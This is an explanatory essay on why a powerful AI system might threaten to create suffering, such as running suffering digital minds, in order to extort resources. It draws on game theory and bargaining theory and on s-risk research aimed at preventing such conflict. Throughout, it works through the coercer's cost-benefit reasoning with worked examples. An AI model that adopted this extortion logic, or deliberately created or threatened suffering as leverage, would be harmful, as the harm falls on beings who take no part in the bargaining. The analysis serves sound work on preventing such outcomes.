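# Threats against an opponent's values: why an AI might threaten suffering instead of seizing resources

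## What it means to threaten someone's values

A threat is a statement that the speaker will do something the other party wants to avoid unless that party does as asked. Economists and strategists have long studied threats between states, between firms, and between criminals and their victims. Since about 2010, a much smaller group of writers has asked what threats between advanced AI systems might look like. They worry most about threats against the things an opponent cares about, rather than the things it owns. If the opponent wants to prevent suffering, the threat would be to cause it.

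The party that makes a threat is the coercer, and the party whose behaviour the coercer hopes to change is the target.

### Force and coercion

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished brute force from coercion. A burglar who drills open a safe uses force, and the owner's wishes matter to him only if the owner can physically get in the way. A robber who points a gun at the owner and asks for the combination uses coercion, because he needs the owner to choose to comply. The owner must understand the demand, be able to meet it, and expect that meeting it will stop the robber from shooting. Killing the owner wouldn't help the robber, who needs the owner alive to open the safe.

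Unlike force, which works by being used, the capacity to hurt works best when the coercer never has to use it. If the target gives in, the harm usually doesn't happen, though a coercer may carry out part of a threat early to show that it is serious. If the target refuses, the coercer has to decide whether to carry out the threat, which would take resources and no longer gain it anything in this case. Most of the damage from coercion therefore comes from threats that fail.

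### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, gives a simple case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her 500 dollars. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her 1,000 dollars. Baumann treats this as a game played once, in three steps. Alice decides whether to make a threat and how much to demand, Bob pays or refuses, and Alice then decides whether to press the button. The demand (D) is 1,000, the execution cost (c) is 500 and the harm (H) is 10,000.

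This is extortion, which means threatening to make the target worse off than the baseline unless it hands something over, when carrying out the threat would not itself benefit the coercer. The baseline is what would have happened if neither side had tried to influence the other. Here, both would have kept their 10,000 dollars, because Alice would never press a button that costs her 500 dollars and returns nothing. Bob falls below that baseline if he pays, and much further below it if he refuses and Alice presses the button.

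In a trade, both parties end up above the baseline. If Alice values her bicycle at 500 dollars and Bob values it at 1,500, selling it to him for 1,000 leaves each of them 500 dollars better off. Retaliation, as Baumann defines it, lowers the welfare of both parties, as carrying out a threat usually does, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act by the other side. In his example, Bob also has a button, which destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own. If Bob presses it only when Alice has pressed hers, he is retaliating. People tend to see proportionate retaliation as legitimate, but Baumann considers retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion, because carrying out a threat does damage whatever the justification.

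Extortion and trade are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest, because in one respect they have the same structure. Suppose we measure from the outcome in which Alice has pressed the button, so she has 9,500 dollars and Bob has nothing. Compared with that, both are better off if Bob pays her any amount under 10,000 dollars not to press it. Alice would be better off even if she paid Bob, as long as she paid less than 500 dollars. They are in effect haggling over how to split a gain of 10,500 dollars, as a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. Whether this counts as extortion or trade depends only on which outcome we measure from.

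### The trouble with baselines

The choice of baseline is often contestable. Suppose an AI system values only the number of paperclips in the world, a common example in writing about AI. A neighbour with enough wire for 1,000 paperclips proposes to make 100 if the system does the neighbour a favour and none if it refuses. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, since the neighbour's actions are the same either way. If the baseline is no paperclips, the neighbour is offering 100. If the baseline is that all the wire becomes paperclips, the neighbour is threatening to withhold at least 900, because the system ends up 900 short if it agrees and 1,000 short if it refuses.

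Baumann suggests that the default is whatever an agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. This settles some cases. If the neighbour had meant to use the wire for a fence, the default is no paperclips and the proposal is a trade. If the neighbour was about to make all 1,000 paperclips for its own reasons and stopped only to extract a favour, the proposal is extortion. But the answer now depends on what the neighbour privately intended, and the neighbour has an incentive to say it planned to build a fence even if it didn't.

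The definition also has some odd results. Baumann points out that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency would count as extortion, because a pure egoist would by default walk past. One could equally read the law as a trade in which everyone agrees to help everyone else. The definition has a worse problem in the other direction. Suppose Alice would get 600 dollars' worth of enjoyment from ruining Bob. She would then press the button anyway, so if Bob pays her not to, the payment counts as a trade under the definition, though Bob would probably disagree.

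Retaliation raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which act was the first harmful one. Two states that have exchanged sanctions for a decade will disagree about which year the dispute began.

Baumann thinks people condemn extortion and accept retaliation for practical reasons. Extortion makes most agents worse off than they would be in a world without it, whereas the possibility of retaliation can keep people cooperating and so may benefit most of them. This seems a plausible explanation of our attitudes, but it is less helpful in a particular dispute, where two parties (or two AI systems) could agree on every fact about who did what and still disagree about whether either had made a threat.

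### Threatening what someone cares about

Suppose the button still costs Alice 500 dollars to press, but it no longer affects Bob's money. Instead it creates something Bob abhors on Alice's own land, such as a shed in which animals live in constant pain. She again demands 1,000 dollars. Suppose also that Bob would give up everything he owns to prevent the shed, so H is still worth 10,000 dollars to him.

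| What happens | Alice has | Bob has, if the button destroys money | Bob has, if the button creates what he abhors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bob pays | 11,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | 9,500 | 0 | 10,000, and the shed exists |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

This is a value-targeted threat, meaning a threat to bring about a state of the world that the target disvalues for its own sake. An outcome's disvalue is how bad it is according to a particular agent's values. The shed has high disvalue for Bob and, apart from the 500 dollars, none for Alice. She has nothing against animals, and she would not have thought of building the shed if Bob had been indifferent to it, because pressing the button would then only have wasted money. Her leverage comes from Bob's concern and her knowledge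 of it.

The bargaining between Alice and Bob is the same as before, at least with these numbers. But if the threat fails, most of the harm now falls on the animals, which took no part in the bargaining and had nothing to concede. Hostage-taking is similar. In one of Baumann's examples, terrorists capture an American journalist and demand a million dollars from the US government. The government would lose no property if the terrorists killed her, but they can make the demand because the government cares whether she lives.

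The argument about AI replaces Alice and Bob with two powerful AI systems. One acts on behalf of people who care about suffering, or has come to care about it through its training. The other wants resources for some unrelated purpose and is indifferent to suffering. The central claim is that a conflict can give the indifferent system a reason to threaten suffering, and perhaps to cause it if its opponent refuses to give in. This happens once the indifferent system works out that its opponent would give up resources to prevent suffering. Without such a conflict, it might still cause a lot of suffering as a side effect, but it would have no reason to cause it deliberately.

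The claim assumes that the coercer can create suffering, or something the target would count as suffering. In most versions of the scenario, it would do this by running digital minds on its own computers. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. The threat can work as long as the target thinks they could, but carrying it out after it fails would be a moral catastrophe only if the minds really suffered. The claim also assumes that the coercer expects to gain more by threatening than by taking what it wants, and that it can make the target believe the threat.

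### S-risks

Research on s-risks, short for suffering risks, concerns far more suffering than that of a single shed of animals. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* uses a 2016 definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that does much of the research in this area, takes "significant" to mean significant relative to the expected future suffering that anyone can influence. Nobody can say exactly where that threshold lies, but nothing so far has come near it. DiGiovanni offers factory farming as a precedent. It plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion land animals a year.

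DiGiovanni follows Baumann's typology and sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Natural s-risks involve no agent, as when wild animals suffer on planets nobody has visited. Incidental s-risks are side effects. For example, a civilisation might run huge numbers of suffering digital workers because that was the cheapest way to do its computing. In agential s-risks, an intelligent being deliberately causes the suffering. Value-targeted threats belong in this category, and Baumann likewise includes agents that threaten to harm others.

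"Deliberately" covers a wide range of motives. DiGiovanni's examples include a sadistic dictator, a regime bent on retribution, and an AI that pursues suffering instead of avoiding it because its training went wrong. All of these want suffering for its own sake, or at least think that someone deserves it. But DiGiovanni notes that AI systems in a conflict might also create suffering purely as a tactic, even if none of them wants it. They would have a strong incentive to avoid this, since the outcome is worse for every party once it has happened. He gives this incentive some weight but doesn't think it is enough, because rational humans have the same incentive to avoid wars, and political scientists have well-studied explanations of why they fight anyway.

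DiGiovanni also gives general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents would rather shape the future around some goal of their own than around making others suffer. The second reason counts heavily against sadistic AI but much less against threats, because a system can threaten suffering to advance nearly any goal.

### Where the idea comes from

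In 2010, writers on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, were arguing about which agents' values would expose them to threats of this kind. From 2017 onward, Baumann wrote a series of posts in which he tried to break extortion into parts that people could study, and perhaps change, separately. In the same period, he and Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea of surrogate goals, which would draw threats towards something harmless.

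The fullest research programme came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, in January 2020. When presenting the agenda, the organisation wrote that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cited the Cold War as a precedent for strategic threats that endanger a whole civilisation.

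People who discuss the topic often repeat this sentence, and it is easy to read too much into it. It is the judgement of one organisation whose main ethical aim is to reduce suffering. It is qualified with "may" and includes no number. "Expected" suffering is probability multiplied by the amount of suffering, so a very unlikely outcome can rank near the top if it would be bad enough.

Later statements by the Center on Long-Term Risk are similar to this one but not identical. Its March 2021 overview put several agential s-risks among the largest s-risks in expectation, a broader claim because it covers malice and retribution as well as threats. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for the Center's experimental work, Mia Taylor named the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between AI systems as the primary concern. The Center's *2025 Plans* described conflict as a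 long-standing focus and a major risk factor.

The emphasis began to shift in 2025. In its review of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) still described its research as mainly about reducing conflict between powerful AI systems, but it singled out malicious personas as especially concerning. These are characters with traits such as spite or sadism that a language model can take on after training. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) gave reasons for studying them and considered this work more relevant to s-risks than other AI safety research agendas. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) keeps deliberately created suffering as the main concern but includes motives unrelated to conflict. By its *Summer Update 2026*, the center was narrowing its experimental work further, to malevolent personas.

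The Center on Long-Term Risk's conceptual work is still about conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, sets out a plan for preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems by changing how they bargain in ways that would leave every party better off. He argues from how much such conflicts could destroy, and does not say how threats rank among sources of suffering. On its *Research* page, the Center says that its 2020 agenda still influences its current priorities, but describes a separate page of priority areas from that year as outdated. So the Center has not withdrawn its 2020 judgement, but its publications from 2025 and 2026 don't restate it. One of its two research streams is now turning to AI systems that might want others to suffer, which is a different danger from systems that would threaten suffering only because the threat is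 useful.

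## Comparing a threat with seizing or destroying resources

An AI system that wants resources and is indifferent to suffering could try to seize them. It has a reason to make threats only if it expects to gain more by threatening than by fighting, or if it wants something it couldn't get by fighting. Even then, it could threaten to destroy its opponent's property, so it needs a further reason to target the opponent's values instead.

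### When a threat pays better than a fight

Suppose Alice wants Bob's 10,000 dollars and could try to take the money by force. On average, she can expect to gain:

chance of success × value taken × share that survives the fight − cost of fighting

If she threatens Bob instead, she can expect to gain:

q × D − (1 − q) × c

The concession probability (q) is Alice's estimate of the chance that Bob gives in. As before, D is her demand and c is what she loses by carrying out the threat. The second formula assumes that Alice punishes every refusal, though in practice she might not.

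Say Alice has a 40% chance of winning, the fight would destroy half of what she takes, and fighting costs her $2,500 whether she wins or loses. As before, her threat is a demand for $1,000 backed by a button that costs $500 to press. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will pay.

| Alice's option | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure, when fighting costs 2,500 | 0.4 × 10,000 × 0.5 − 2,500 | loses 500 |
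| Threat | 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 | gains 400 |
| Seizure, when fighting costs 500 | 0.4 × 10,000 × 0.5 − 500 | gains 1,500 |
| Threat, when Bob will hit back | 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 2,500 | loses 400 |

The threat is clearly better when fighting is expensive, and the two options are equally good when fighting costs 1,600 dollars. If fighting costs only 500 dollars, seizing the resources is better even if Bob is certain to pay, because this threat can never bring in more than the 1,000 dollars Alice asks for. The numbers are invented, and Alice could change some of them by asking for more, though Bob would then be less likely to pay.

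In the last row, Bob again has a button that can destroy 2,000 dollars of Alice's money. If Alice expects him to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her 2,500 dollars in total, so she does better to leave him alone. Baumann makes the same point about the Cold War in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Each superpower could have done enormous damage to the other, but it would have made little sense for either to demand money under threat of a nuclear attack.

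A party that would lose a fight may still be able to make an effective threat. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains this by comparing strength with the power to hurt. Armies of equal strength can block each other, but one side's power to hurt the other doesn't shield it from being hurt. Bob's button may make Alice less willing to press hers, but it wouldn't make losing his money any less painful. Schelling's example is Cyprus, where the Greeks and the Turks could hurt each other for many years although neither could take what it wanted by force.

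### When the coercer is much stronger

Suppose instead that Alice has overwhelming power. She has a 95% chance of winning, 90% of the money survives, and fighting costs her 100 dollars, so seizure gains her 8,450 dollars on average. To do as well by threatening to press her button, she would have to demand at least that much. Even if she demanded all 10,000 dollars, she would need about an 85% chance that Bob would pay. He would have little reason to pay, because he would lose everything either way, so she might as well seize the money.

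An AI system would have reason to threaten suffering to get resources only if it couldn't easily take them. This suggests a conflict between systems of roughly similar strength, or one in which the weaker side can still do a lot of harm. A system far ahead of all the others might still cause suffering for other reasons, but it would have little need to bargain for resources.

States seem to prefer seizure when it is easy. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) gives figures from the political scientist Daniel Altman, who counted how states gained territory between 1918 and 2016. They took it by fait accompli 112 times, occupying the land first and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight for it. They won it through publicly declared threats only 13 times. The article calls these numbers slightly misleading, and they would leave out threats made in private.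 Armies can also take and hold land, so the figures are weak evidence about disputes over other things.

Altman has since written a book, *Taking Territory*, based on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's notice of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), states since 1945 have more often seized small regions and then tried to avoid a war, whereas earlier conquerors often started a war and occupied large territories. This is what we'd expect if states were looking for territory they could seize with little fighting. They sometimes misjudge how much fighting will follow, and Altman finds that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945.

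However, Schelling's historical examples seem to conflict with the idea that overwhelming power makes threats unnecessary, since strong countries have made many threats. He thinks pure violence is most conspicuous between unequal countries, where nobody doubts who would win. Hitler could threaten Austria brutally because Austria could not mount a serious military defense. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, and Schelling attributes the Danes' submission to violence that Germany held in reserve.

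One reason is that even a one-sided fight uses up resources, and a demand for surrender may get the same result with fewer. But when a strong state says "hand it over or we'll take it", carrying out the threat would benefit the state, so this isn't extortion in the sense used here. If the target refuses, the state seizes the resources. The seizure may be terrible for the people in its way, but it gives the state no reason to create suffering that is useful only as a threat.

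The other reason is that conquerors often want things victory doesn't give them. Schelling takes an example from Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer, who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian leader. The Persian could scatter his enemies and occupy their land, but he wanted them to come down from the hills, settle in their houses and submit to him. So he burned some villages and sent prisoners to tell the other tribes that theirs would be next. Caesar preferred to keep several hundred hostages from the tribes of Gaul he trusted least, so he didn't have to send an army each time he wanted to threaten them.

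Overwhelming power therefore removes the need for threats only when the coercer can take what it wants. It is hard to say how much this limit matters for AI. Human conquerors needed the people they conquered to farm the land and pay taxes, but an AI system that could do all its own work might want very little from a defeated opponent.

### Why rational parties fight anyway

Even when seizing resources is profitable, both sides can do better by making a deal. When fighting costs Alice 500 dollars, she expects to gain 1,500 dollars from it. Bob loses everything if she wins, so he expects to lose 4,000 dollars, plus whatever he spends on defending himself. Both would be better off if he paid her, say, 2,500 dollars and they didn't fight.

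*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that this holds very generally. In its example, two states are dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 30 dollars to each state on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least 31 dollars. More generally, if p is the first state's chance of winning and the costs of war are measured as shares of the prize, both states will accept any deal that gives the first state between p minus its own cost and p plus the second state's cost. This range exists as long as war costs both sides something. The result mainly assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over.

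The puzzle is then why rational parties ever fight. One of Fearon's answers is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating both. Asking doesn't help, because a state that wouldn't fight has a reason to claim that it would.

In 1904, Russian leaders refused Japan's offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they were sure their army was stronger and that Japan wouldn't dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses than Russia had about Japan. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

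Fearon's other main answer is a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a deal to war and still be unable to make it, because one of them would later have an incentive to break it. A state that is about to become much stronger could promise to keep its demands modest, but nothing would hold it to that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's answers to states racing to build superintelligence, and gives commitment problems more weight as a cause of pre-emptive war.

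Fearon also considered a third cause, that some prizes can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War. He found it less convincing, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) later argued that we should treat these cases as commitment problems rather than as a separate explanation.

The same applies to threats. Bob has a reason to say he doesn't care about the animals in Alice's shed even if he does, so Alice has a reason not to believe him. If he pays, she can make the same demand next week, with 1,000 dollars more to spend on backing it up.

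In one of Fearon's models, one state chooses how much to take, and the other either accepts this or goes to war. If the first state doesn't know how much the second wants to avoid war, its best choice usually carries some risk of one, because taking less would mean giving up gains that the second might have tolerated. A coercer choosing its demand faces much the same trade-off. Even one that calculates perfectly may make threats that it expects to fail some of the time, and if it punishes refusals, some of the threatened harm will happen.

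### What is wrong with threatening assets

Nothing so far explains why a coercer would threaten what its opponent cares about rather than its opponent's resources. In theory, Alice's threat to press the first button, which would destroy Bob's money, worked as well as the threat involving the shed.

Carrying out a threat against assets may destroy what the threatener wants. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the first button, he has nothing left that she could ask for. If she builds the shed instead, he still has his 10,000 dollars and may pay her to take the shed down. Schelling describes a similar problem in Europe between about 1648 and the Napoleonic Wars, when monarchs mostly fought over territory and destroying property only lowered the value of what both sides wanted.

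This difficulty goes away if the coercer can destroy one thing and demand another, as when someone threatens to burn down a house unless the owner hands over cash. It also matters less to a coercer with many targets, because a gang that burns down one shop can still collect from the others. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, model gangs that demand money from shops, and find that some destruction of property can occur even when everyone acts rationally.

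Owners can also defend their assets. Schelling argues that in both world wars, armies generally had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could do decisive harm to the enemy's country. Nuclear weapons changed this, because a missile can reach a city before the defending army is defeated. Carrying out a value-targeted threat may not even require reaching the target's territory. Alice can build the shed on her own land, so Bob can't protect the animals by guarding his property. He also can't move them or buy replacements, as he might with goods in a warehouse.

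One of Schelling's examples comes close to this. Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, was holding out in the Acropolis against Athenian exiles and their Spartan allies. He had a strong position and plenty of food and drink, and Herodotus thought the besiegers would have given up after a while. But they caught the defenders' children, who were being sent out of the country. The defenders cared more about their children than about anything inside the walls, so they agreed to leave Attica within five days in exchange for the children's return.

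The Hippias case probably understates how hard it would be to defend against a similar threat from an AI system that could create digital minds. The besiegers had to capture the children before they could use them as leverage, but such a system wouldn't need to capture anyone.

But some assets are very hard to defend. Schelling wrote in the original preface to *Arms and Influence* that it is easier to destroy than to create (quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*, 2026). A house may take several years of labour to build, and anyone with a box of matches can burn it down in an hour. If the target depends on something that is easy to hit and slow to replace, such as a dam or a specialised factory, a coercer may not need to find out what the target values.

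The privacy of the coercer's own territory can also weaken its threat. Bob can see whether his house is still standing, but he may be unable to tell what is in Alice's shed, whether the animals are really in pain, or whether she would release them once he met her demand. If he can't check, he has less reason to give in. Checking could be even harder with digital minds, since inspecting the computers might not show whether the minds on them suffer.

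### How large the threatened harm can be

An asset threat can harm the target by no more than the asset is worth to it. Alice's first button can cost Bob at most 10,000 dollars, because that is all he has. The harm from building sheds isn't limited by what Bob owns. If he thinks a hundred sheds are a hundred times as bad as one, the harm grows with the number that Alice can afford to build.

The difference between threatening suffering and destroying resources is greatest if the target is an altruist that values its resources only for the suffering they could prevent. If everything it owned were destroyed, it could no longer prevent that suffering. But a richer coercer might be able to create far more suffering than the target could ever have prevented, and could threaten to do so.

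Alice still can't gain more than Bob has, however many sheds she threatens to build. Larger threats also usually cost more to carry out. If each shed costs 500 dollars, ten cost 5,000, and Alice could expect to break even on a demand for 1,000 dollars only if she thought Bob was at least 83% likely to pay. Baumann also points out this trade-off, and concludes that a coercer that can choose the size of its threat wouldn't necessarily make it as large as possible. But the target's wealth doesn't limit the damage when a large threat fails.

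The contrast between assets and values isn't always this sharp. Some people's concern levels off as the numbers grow, so a thousandth shed would add little to it. This puts a rough limit on how much a threat against their values can matter to them. An asset can also be worth nearly everything to its owner. If an AI system ran in a single data centre and had no copies elsewhere, destroying the building would end all its plans.

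### Things that nobody can seize

A coercer may want something it can't seize, such as the other party's work, a secret or a promise to stay out of some region in future. As Schelling put it, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." In his example from unarmed combat, a policeman who knocks a man out then has to carry him to jail. With a painful hold that eases when the man walks along, the policeman can make him walk there instead.

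This is a good reason to threaten rather than seize, but the threat doesn't have to be against the opponent's values. Someone who wants a password could threaten to burn down the owner's house. The argument supports threats against values only when assets are a poor target for one of the other reasons.

It also has exceptions. Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money, and that Alice's button would cancel the degree and erase everything he learned from it. He would hate to lose it, but she can't extort him because he has nothing she could use. If a coercer could copy an AI system's files and run them, however, it might be able to seize knowledge that a human would have had to reveal. A promise is also difficult to extract, because it is useful only if the target will keep it after the threat has passed, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

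### Knowing what the target values

Schelling says that a coercer must know what its adversary treasures and fears to exploit a power to hurt. He also thinks coercion works best when the coercer gets much less satisfaction from the adversary's pain than from what the adversary can do for it. If each side mainly wanted the other to suffer, they would hurt each other instead of bargaining. An AI system that is indifferent to suffering fits his description of a party with room to bargain better than a sadistic one does.

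An indifferent system would still need to know what its opponent cares about. Baumann notes that an agent that successfully hides or misrepresents its values makes it harder for a coercer to find the most effective threat. The threat also has to target the values of whoever decides whether to concede. The German bombs that fell on London in 1940 threatened the people underneath them, but in Schelling's account, they were mostly a cause of inefficiency for Churchill, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. He wasn't going to change his decisions over a few casualties. Similarly, an AI system could represent people who care deeply about suffering and still give suffering little weight when deciding whether to concede.

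Almost any agent has some use for resources, so a coercer that knows little about its opponent may do better to threaten the opponent's resources than its values.

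## Calculating what the threatened harm costs each side

A coercer that knows what its opponent values must still decide whether a threat is worth making, and the target must decide whether to give in. Both decisions depend partly on how likely the coercer is to carry out the threat. To consider only what each side would lose, suppose for now that Alice is certain to press her button if Bob refuses, and that Bob knows this.

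### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann uses three ratios to judge whether extortion is likely to work. He names only the threat ratio; "gain ratio" and "concession ratio" are labels added here for the other two.

| Ratio | What it compares | Formula | Alice's original threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain ratio | What Alice gains if Bob pays, and what she loses by pressing | D / c | 1,000 / 500 = 2 |
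| Concession ratio | What Bob loses by paying, and how much more he loses if he refuses | D / (H − D) | 1,000 / 9,000 = about 0.11 |
| Threat ratio | The harm to Bob, and the cost to Alice of causing it | H / c | 10,000 / 500 = 20 |

Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the gain ratio is above 1, the concession ratio is below 1 and the threat ratio is above 1. He thinks all three have to favour the coercer, so a target is fairly safe if any one of them is bad enough for the coercer.

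Baumann illustrates this by changing one detail of the story at a time. If pressing the button cost Alice 5,000 dollars, the gain ratio would fall to 0.2, and she would risk far more than she could win. If she demanded 9,000 dollars, the concession ratio would rise to 9, and paying would be almost as bad for Bob as being ruined. If the button destroyed all of Alice's money along with Bob's, the threat ratio would be 1. Baumann finds it plausible that extortion would fail in this last case, although he sees no fundamental obstacle to it.

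He offers the thresholds as rough expectations and doesn't derive them. At a gain ratio of 1, Alice's threat breaks even if Bob is as likely to give in as to refuse. At a ratio of 2, it breaks even if Bob has a one in three chance of giving in. A coercer nearly certain of success could accept a ratio well below 1.

The limit on the concession ratio is harder to justify if Bob is certain that Alice will press, because he then does better to pay any amount under 10,000 dollars. Even if she demands 9,000, paying leaves him with 1,000 that he would otherwise lose. A limit of 1 makes sense if Bob thinks there is only an even chance that Alice will follow through.

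Conceding may also cost more than the demand because, as Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in can encourage others to make threats. If paying Alice led two more people to extort 1,000 dollars each from Bob, conceding would cost him 3,000 dollars, and the concession ratio would be about 0.43.

When both sides measure outcomes in money, the threat ratio adds no information to the other two ratios, because it equals the gain ratio multiplied by one plus the inverse of the concession ratio. Here that is 2 × (1 + 9) = 20. If the gain ratio is above 1 and the concession ratio is below 1, the threat ratio must be above 2, so a threat can never fail only the threat ratio test. For example, the button that ruins both players also fails the gain ratio test, because Alice would risk 10,000 dollars to gain 1,000, a ratio of 0.1.

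### Why the threat ratio needs a common unit

Alice and Bob both count in dollars, and each values every dollar equally. Two AI systems with unrelated goals may have no unit like this to share. Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The mathematician John Nash pointed out in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that this function isn't unique. If we multiply all the numbers by the same positive amount, or add the same amount to each, they still describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

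Baumann uses part of this freedom when he sets both players' baseline to zero. This doesn't change the three ratios, because they depend only on differences between outcomes. Multiplying one player's utilities by a constant doesn't change the gain ratio, which compares two amounts of Alice's utility, or the concession ratio, which compares two amounts of Bob's, because the constant cancels out. But it does change the threat ratio, which divides Bob's utility by Alice's. If we count Bob's losses in cents and Alice's in dollars, the threat ratio rises from 20 to 2,000. If we count his in thousands of dollars, it falls to 0.02. Neither player would behave differently, so saying that the ratio is above or below 1 means nothing until we have some way to compare the two scales.

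A resource that both sides can use gives us a common unit for measuring the harm. We can ask how much of it each side would give up to stop Alice from pressing the button. Alice would give up 500 dollars and Bob 10,000, whatever scales we use for their utilities. These amounts measure what each would pay, which is what matters in bargaining, but not who would suffer more, since a rich man might pay more to save his lawn than a poor man could pay to save his house.

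These amounts are estimates, and each side has to guess the other's. Daniel Ellsberg described a similar game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture that RAND reprinted in 1968. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic, because the estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

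### How much a threat could extract

Baumann's example starts with a demand for 1,000 dollars, but Alice might be able to get more. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations that involve threats.

The earlier theory starts from what each party will have if they fail to agree. Its solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that outcome. If they can pay each other money, and each values every dollar equally, they split the gain from agreement in half. In the 1953 version, the parties also choose what will happen if they fail to agree. Each commits to a threat, and they then bargain knowing that both threats will take effect unless they reach a deal.

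If Alice makes no threat, she and Bob have 10,000 dollars each without an agreement. An agreement wouldn't increase their total, so they have nothing to bargain over. If she commits to pressing the button, failing to agree leaves her with 9,500 dollars and Bob with nothing. An agreement now saves them 10,500 dollars in total. Splitting that equally adds 5,250 dollars to what each would have without an agreement, so Alice ends up with 14,750 dollars and Bob with 5,250.

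Alice has gained 4,750 dollars without pressing anything. This is half the difference between the harm and the cost, or (H − c) / 2. In general, each party does best with the threat that would leave it furthest ahead of the other if they fail to agree, so it can make sense to threaten something that would hurt both.

On this account, a threat ratio of 1 is a meaningful boundary as long as we measure both sides' losses in money. Alice extracts something if pressing the button would cost Bob more than it would cost her, and nothing if it would cost them the same. This matches Baumann's intuition about the button that ruins both of them.

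The answer doesn't depend much on Nash's way of dividing the gains. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the main theories of bargaining and arbitration all give the same result when the players can make side payments. Their example is two hot-dog vendors choosing between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes 3 dollars per customer and the second makes 1. If both go to the beach, they share the customers and make 300 and 100 dollars. If the second goes to the airport instead, they make 680 dollars in total. Under these theories, they split the extra 280 dollars equally, so the first vendor pays the second 160 dollars to stay away from the beach, and they end up with 440 and 240.

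Nash's result relies on strong assumptions. Kalai and Kalai list binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a longer paper from the same year, they say they aren't trying to describe how people behave. They also quote the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who said that a bargaining situation has variable threats only if each player can commit to carrying out the threat it chooses. If Alice can't commit, both of them have 10,000 dollars if they fail to agree, and she gains nothing. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give the solution a firmer basis and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off game.

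The split also assumes that neither side can impose its terms. If Alice could make a single offer and refuse to negotiate, and Bob was certain she would press, she could ask for almost all of his 10,000 dollars. If Bob could commit to his own terms first, she might get much less than 4,750 dollars.

### When the threat is against the target's values

Suppose again that Alice threatens to build her sheds. In Bob's judgment, each dollar she spends on them does harm h, and each dollar he keeps does good g because he spends it on things he cares about.

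If Bob refuses, Alice spends c dollars and does h × c of harm. If he pays, he loses the g × D of good that his money would have done. Paying is better for him only if

h × c > g × D

If carrying out the threat costs 500 dollars and the demand is for 1,000, h has to be more than twice g, meaning Bob has to think that a dollar spent on the sheds does more than twice as much harm as one of his own dollars does good. If paying would invite two more demands of the same size, h would have to be more than six times g.

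We can also write the condition as h / g > D / c. The right-hand side is Baumann's gain ratio, so the more Alice asks for relative to what she is prepared to spend, the more harm each dollar must do.

This avoids the problem of scale, because h and g are both in Bob's units. The ratio h / g is the threat ratio in a form that makes sense for agents with different values. The harm from the sheds is worth h × c / g dollars to Bob, and dividing that by Alice's cost, c, gives h / g. In the original example, Bob would give up 10,000 dollars to prevent a shed that costs 500 dollars to build, so h is 20 times g.

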